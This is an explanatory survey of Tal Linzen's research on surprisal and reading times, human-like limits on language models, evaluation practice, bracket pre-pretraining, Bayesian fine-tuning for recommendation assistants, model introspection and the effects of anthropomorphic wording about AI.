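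This is the strongest evidence in Linzen's work for a second process besides prediction. Surprisal may capture how hard it is to recognize a word and fit it into a sentence when the reader makes no mistake, while rereading may reflect detecting and repairing a mistake. The study does not establish how the repair works. Its estimates for individual sentences were also too uncertain to test whether surprisal explains why some are harder than others, and all the materials were in English.

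### The best defense of surprisal theory

Neither study rules out a language model whose surprisal would be high enough, and Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) built one in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*. They trained three sizes of GPT-2 further on the benchmark's garden-path sentences so that the models' surprisal, converted into milliseconds, came closer to people's reading times. They tested the models on held-out sentences with different ambiguous verbs and different words in the critical region.

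The adjusted models captured the slowdowns on those new sentences. They were also better than before at predicting how people read ordinary text, and they kept their general language abilities. Models trained on one kind of garden-path sentence captured the difficulty of other kinds, so they had learned more than which verbs cause difficulty. They still failed to capture difficulties that researchers usually attribute to memory.

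This refutes the claim that no language model's surprisal could produce such large effects. It is much weaker evidence that people share the adjusted models' expectations, because the team used reading times to set the models' probabilities. Eye movements are also hard to explain with surprisal. Ordinary models already predict about the right delay when readers keep going without looking back, so a model with enough surprisal to explain the rereading should overestimate that delay, unless people's expectations vary a great deal from one reading to the next. Yoshida and colleagues could not test this with their reading times, which came from people who could not look back.

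Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, proves that, under mild conditions, there is always a language model whose surprisal rises in step with the difficulty of words in a given context. Let d be the difficulty of a word in its context, on any scale. Define the word's probability as e^(−d) divided by Z, where Z is the sum of e^(−d) over all the words that could appear there. The word's surprisal, using natural logarithms, is then d + log Z. Because log Z is constant within a given context, surprisal differs from difficulty only by a constant there, whatever the pattern of difficulty. No test can therefore refute a version of surprisal theory that allows any language model.

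Researchers have usually avoided this problem by assuming that the right model is the one that best predicts ordinary text. This version of the theory can be tested, and recent evidence goes against it. Beyond a certain point, as models get better at predicting text, they fit reading times less well. Cotterell concludes that surprisal theory needs a model with independent support, for instance from what psychologists know about memory. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) similarly argues that today's models are too opaque for a good fit to reveal much about how people predict words.

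Surprisal is still a useful measure. In *Surprisal Outperforms Other Automatically Computable Predictive Metrics*, Vrazitulis, McCurdy and Vasishth tested five alternatives to it on the 2024 benchmark, several of which came from theories of memory. None was systematically better than surprisal, and where surprisal predicted too small an effect, the others tended to do even worse.

### Less superhuman models

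Linzen had already proposed the kind of independent constraint that Cotterell asks for. Oh and Linzen (2025) argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that large language models (LLMs) have become poor models of readers because they predict words too well. Byung-Doh Oh is a linguist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The essay appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026.

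Part of the problem is how much information the models have memorized. An English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million words by age 12. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many, and such models can memorize a passage after seeing it just a few times. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model is likely to predict "Tupelo", but many readers never knew where he was born or have forgotten.

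Models also have an almost perfect memory of the text in front of them. When a passage repeats, they can predict the second copy with near certainty, while people read it only somewhat faster. People are more likely than models to accept "The keys on the table is rusty", because they lose track of which noun is the subject. Oh and Linzen suspect the models' memory also helps them with garden-path sentences, since a model may be able to keep several possible structures available at once.

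They suggest training models on amounts of text closer to what a person encounters, removing facts that most readers would not know, and making earlier words harder to retrieve. They also recommend revisiting recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which have to compress what they have read. They acknowledge that the evidence for their diagnosis is mostly correlational. In one experiment they cite, Abishek Thamma and Micha Heilbron found that fading memory helped a model learn language but made it worse at predicting reading times. They therefore want researchers to run experiments where they first ask people what they know and then measure how those people read about it.

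Timkey and colleagues tested the suggestion about garden-path sentences with networks that build explicit sentence structures as they process text. They limited the number of structures a network could keep to between 1 and 1,000. The predicted garden-path effects were largest when the networks kept roughly two to ten structures, but they were still far too small. The effects remained too small even when the team allowed only structures that fit the misleading interpretation. The networks gave "remained" too high a probability, although the word is ungrammatical under that interpretation. The number of structures in memory therefore cannot be the main reason the predicted effects were too small, at least in these networks. Keeping more structures also improved the fit to ordinary sentences, which is the opposite of what one would expect if human readers had a fixed limit.

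### Forgetting like a person

Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, including Linzen and Dillon, studied memory more broadly in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026). Linzen's funding included support from an NSF institute for research on AI assistants. Developers increasingly use language models to simulate users when training and testing assistants. If the simulated users never forget anything, the resulting assistant may rely too much on real users' memory.

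The team gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks ranged from repeating digits to retelling a story and finding a route on a memorized map. People recalled 6.88 digits on average, while every model recalled up to twenty without error. Telling the models to imitate a person with limited memory made little consistent difference, except in the story task. Showing GPT-5.4 five participants' answers helped, but only if they were from the same task.

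In a method that worked better, the model read the material, wrote notes in at most four labeled slots, and then answered from the notes alone. Four is a common estimate of how many chunks of information people can hold in mind. Wang and colleagues scored the models' similarity to people from 0 to 1, where 1 means the models' scores have the same distribution as people's. The notes raised the similarity of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from China, by 0.61 on the digit task. On questions about a Wikipedia passage, the notes made no difference to Claude Opus 4.6, perhaps because four good summaries can hold most of what a short passage contains.

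People and models with similar scores also made different mistakes. After getting one digit wrong, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 56% for models told to be forgetful and 94% for models with four slots. The models told to be forgetful tended to repeat the whole list with a digit or two changed, while those with four slots often left off the end.

The last experiment tested whether limiting a model's memory makes it better at choosing teaching materials. The team wrote ten fictional biographies in four versions each, for example with key facts repeated or irrelevant details added, and 100 people answered questions about them from memory. The team then compared pairs of these texts to see whether models and people did better on the same one. The best model, Llama 3 8B with four slots, matched the human result about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.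 Other models did not improve consistently, so this is only preliminary evidence that a model with limited memory is a better stand-in for a student.

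## Google and the study of how language models learn

Linzen has also worked at Google for most of his second period at NYU. His website and the byline of *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a post on Google's research blog, both give his title as research scientist. The only source for a start date is The Org, which gives December 2021. This is plausible, since his first paper with Fei Sha, then at Google, appeared in 2022. Linzen's publication list includes five papers each with Sha and Sjoerd van Steenkiste, and two from 2026 with Katja Filippova, another Google researcher.

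At both Google and NYU, Linzen works on post-training, evaluation and interpretability. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict words in a huge collection of text. Post-training then turns the model into a useful assistant, for example by training it to imitate good answers. Evaluation measures what a model can do, and interpretability research studies how the numbers inside a model produce its behavior.

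### The 2020 essay

In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020), written while he was still at Johns Hopkins, Linzen set out his main criticism of how the field measured progress. The usual method was to pretrain a network on any amount of text, fine-tune it on a benchmark's training examples, and test it on more examples from the same source. Leaderboards then ranked models by their average scores. Linzen called this Pretraining-Agnostic Identically Distributed (PAID) evaluation.

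"Pretraining-agnostic" means that the rankings did not account for how much text a model had learned from. By Linzen's estimates, BERT learned from 3.3 billion words in 2018, and Google's T5 learned from about 130 billion a year later. T5 differed from BERT mainly in scale, but it scored 88.9% on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, over 20 points above BERT and just below the 89.8% scored by untrained people. A model that learned well from as few words as people do, under 100 million, would still rank below T5, so leaderboards gave researchers little reason to build one.

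"Identically distributed" means that the test examples share the quirks of the training examples. Crowdworkers asked to write a sentence that contradicts another often just insert "not". A model can then score well by answering "contradiction" whenever it sees a negative word, and the test will not expose the mistake. Linzen had documented failures of this kind in his work on shortcuts in inference.

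Linzen proposed a "Generalization Leaderboard" to run alongside existing leaderboards. Every model would learn from the same text, which would come in several sizes, including some below 100 million words. Researchers would train models separately in several languages, test them on examples written by experts, and never fine-tune them on the benchmark. Children also learn by seeing and touching things, but Linzen argued that this was unlikely to make up the difference between 50 million words and 130 billion, and that researchers should measure how much it helps.

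The complaint about data still holds, since Llama 3 was trained on roughly a hundred times as much text as T5. The complaint about benchmarks applies less to current models, which can do many new tasks from a written instruction without fine-tuning. Linzen had wanted models that needed little instruction, but they came from training on ever more text, the approach he doubted. Their success does not refute the essay, which granted that such models were valuable in applications and aimed for a model that learns as people do. But their success does count against his suspicion that scale would bring little progress toward flexible generalization.

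The BabyLM Challenge put part of the proposal into practice. Entrants train language models on text closer in kind and amount to what children encounter. According to DBLP, a computer science bibliography, Linzen co-wrote the reports on the 2023 and 2024 rounds and the calls for papers for 2024 and 2025.

### Brackets before English

A model can also learn from less text if it starts with a better inductive bias. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Hu, Petty and colleagues, including Linzen, gave models such a bias by training them on strings of brackets before English, a step known as pre-pretraining. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2025, a leading computational linguistics conference, according to NYU.

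A formal language is a set of strings that follow an exact rule. Earlier research suggested that the most helpful formal languages were those with complex dependencies like the ones in human language. But Transformers cannot learn every such language, and Hu and colleagues suspected that a model gains little from a rule it cannot learn, so they looked for languages that could also be defined in C-RASP, a restricted programming language. Every language that can be defined in C-RASP can be recognized by some Transformer, and evidence suggests that Transformers learn these languages well enough to handle strings longer than those in training.

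| Formal language | Example | Hierarchical structure | Definable in C-RASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of bracket (1-Dyck) | `((()))` | Yes | Yes |
| Several types, properly nested (k-Dyck) | `([{}])` | Yes | No |
| Several types, free to cross (k-Shuffle Dyck) | `([{])}` | Yes | Yes |
| A string and its copy (ww) | `123123` | No | No |

The team trained a Transformer with 160 million weights on one of these languages and then on about 665 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They measured its loss, or average surprisal on text it had not seen. The crossing brackets helped most and needed only the smallest amount they tried, about 30 million tokens. Larger amounts helped less and eventually made the model worse. The copying language did not reduce the loss, and random strings increased it.

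They also tested the models on pairs of sentences such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain", where only the first is grammatical. Training first on any of the four formal languages improved accuracy on this test, but training first on extra English did not.

A model with one billion weights reached a certain loss after 1.63 billion tokens of ordinary training. When it was trained on crossing brackets first, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer.

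Two checks suggest that the rule itself was responsible. Strings that matched the frequencies of one-, two- or three-symbol sequences but did not follow the bracket rule helped less. The team also looked at the model's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and identified the half that mattered most for the brackets. After training on English, the model did better with only those heads than with only a random half, so it had evidently reused what it learned from the brackets.

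Cutting the data by a third leaves most of the gap that Linzen complained about. Hu and colleagues cite estimates that models need 100,000 to a million times as much data as people to reach human-level performance. Accuracy also fell on some kinds of grammatical test. Researchers are still looking for better starting languages. In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026) propose one based on the hypothesis that innate constraints limit what a child will consider.

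### Learning to update beliefs

Linzen's main experiment on post-training concerns a different kind of learning, which happens during a conversation. An assistant that recommends flights should infer a user's preferences from their choices, and Bayes' rule gives the best way to do this. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences, multiplies it by the probability of the user's choice given those preferences, and rescales the results so they add to 1. In the simplest case, if 624 sets of preferences are equally likely and a choice is compatible with only 200 of them, the probability of each of those 200 rises from 1/624 to 1/200, and the probability of each of the others falls to zero.

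In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, Qiu, Sha and colleagues built a program called the Bayesian Assistant that does this exactly. They simulated 624 types of user with different preferences for departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. After every round, the team tested the assistant on new sets of flights, where guessing would score 33%.

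The Bayesian Assistant improved from 58% after one round to 81% after five. The best of eight language models reached 58%, and most barely improved after the first round. People who took the assistant's role for a smaller set of users improved from 39% to 47%.

The team then used two methods to fine-tune three models with seven to nine billion weights each. In "oracle teaching", the models imitated an assistant that always chose the user's preferred flight. In "Bayesian teaching", they imitated the Bayesian Assistant, including its mistakes. The fine-tuning data included no hotels or shopping. The table gives accuracy after the last round for Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, in that order.

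| Fine-tuning | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 / 38 / 37% | 37 / 41 / 36% | 54 / 59 / 43% |
| Oracle teaching | 61 / 62 / 53% | 53 / 56 / 48% | 61 / 63 / 66% |
| Bayesian teaching | 76 / 75 / 68% | 66 / 65 / 59% | 73 / 70 / 69% |

Language models learn better from the Bayesian Assistant's educated guesses than from correct answers. Early in a conversation there is too little evidence to infer the correct answer, so a model that imitates it is partly learning to guess beyond the evidence. The Bayesian Assistant always makes the best inference from what the user has done so far. The shopping results matter most in practice, because real products vary in too many ways for anyone to write an exact Bayesian program.

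The advantage of Bayesian teaching was less clear when the users were 500 real people. Their choices did not always match their stated preferences, which lowered all the scores. The original models did fairly well without learning anything about the individual, probably because most people want cheap flights. The models with Bayesian teaching still improved from round to round, and they did better than the Bayesian Assistant, which handled inconsistent choices less well.

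Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models, or models trained to reason in words, would benefit. The models they tested are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the low starting scores don't indicate how well current assistants would perform. Linzen has continued the work with Polina Tsvilodub and others in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026).

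In his reading studies, Linzen looks for models with human limitations. But he and his co-authors on the flight study write that assistants should usually follow the norms of good reasoning, even when people do not.

### Can models introspect?

Several groups have reported that language models can introspect, meaning they can detect and report their own internal states. *Looking Inward* (2024), by Felix Binder and colleagues, presented evidence that a model can predict its own behavior better than another model with the same information can. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested introspection more directly on the company's Claude models. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey added numbers representing a concept to these activations, a technique called steering, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected "thought". Claude detected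 some injections and rarely reported one that had not happened.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in a strong sense requires privileged access, meaning that the model's report must depend on internal information that the input alone does not provide. The model must also represent something about its own representations, such as "my normal state was altered". A simple alarm that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers get too large could pass Lindsey's test but would not meet this second requirement.

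In Lindsey's experiment, steering a model also put it in an unusual state, so its answers could not show whether it was detecting the steering or the unusual state. Singh and colleagues separated the two with a condition they called "gaslight", in which they used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept but did not change its activations. They could not test the version of Claude that Lindsey had used, so they ran the experiment on models with public weights.

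Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's result when they could answer only "injection" or "nothing", but they also often answered "injection" on the gaslight trials. With a third option for a manipulated prompt, Llama did little better than chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result but failed with three options.

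They also examined experiments that lacked privileged access. Li Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations and asked the model to predict which group new sentences belonged to. The sentences described right and wrong actions, so the model could succeed by judging the actions. When Singh's team removed the link between the groups and the meaning of the sentences, accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the larger group.

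Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models to predict how strongly they held a fact, such as the capital of France, when a text contradicted it. On one version of this task, Gemma was 48% accurate. A simple classifier given only the initial numerical codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was 57% accurate.

Linzen raised the same objection about shortcuts in inference, and it does not show that models cannot introspect. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could monitor its states without knowing whether a prompt or an injection had caused them. They conclude that the evidence is insufficient and ask that future studies examine the mechanism inside the model as well as its answers.

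Lindsey gave feedback on the paper but does not appear to have published a reply. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), which came out two months earlier, is more positive. It reports that the most advanced models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would respond, and offers evidence about the mechanism. Whether models meet Singh and colleagues' second requirement would still be a separate question, because a model can use information about itself without representing it as information about itself.

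### Symbols inside networks

To study a network's mechanisms, researchers need to know how it stores information. Linguists usually describe a sentence as a structure made of symbols, but a network stores it as vectors (lists of numbers). If a network simply added the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", it would get the same total for "dogs chase cats".

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a solution that their co-author Paul Smolensky had proposed in 1990. It gives one vector f to each word and another vector r to each role, such as subject or object. Multiplying every number in f by every number in r gives a grid, written f ⊗ r, that represents the word in that role. The grids for a sentence are added together and converted into a single vector:

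W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

W and b are numbers that the researchers fit to the network. They trained this formula to approximate a network's own vectors, replaced those vectors with the approximations, and checked whether the network still gave the right answer. Small networks that reversed lists of letters were still right at least 99.98% of the time in each of ten runs when the roles recorded a letter's position from both ends of the list, but a version that ignored order did poorly.

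The formula also closely approximated vectors in seven large language models. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which the team edited the vectors for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to change the role of "clever", and the network then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formula even worked for a word in a role it had never had when the team fitted the formula. This suggests that networks can combine words and roles systematically, although the much smaller networks in COGS had often failed to do so.

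The method requires researchers to guess the roles in advance. Its formula describes how information is arranged but not how the network produces that arrangement. A good fit does not prove that the network uses every distinction in the formula.

### How people talk about AI

Critics argue that words such as "hallucination" encourage people to imagine a mind behind an AI system. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording changes opinions. Their analysis covers 815 people in the United States, most of whom read articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half the versions used human-like terms such as "think", and the others used terms such as "mechanisms" instead. Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, jobs, safety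 testing and AI's overall effect on society.

The wording made little or no difference. When the team combined the two technologies, the evidence favored no meaningful effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. A separate group of 97 people had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing after reading articles that warned of catastrophic risks from AI, so one reading session was enough to change some opinions. The experiment cannot rule out that the wording has a small effect, or one that builds up over years of exposure.

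Linzen and his co-authors used the warnings to check that their method could detect a change, and did not endorse them. They take no position on whether it is philosophically appropriate to describe AI in human terms. Linzen has been more direct about meaning. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), he and the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern argued that a model's words may refer to things in the world even if the model learned only from text, because the text's history connects it to those things.
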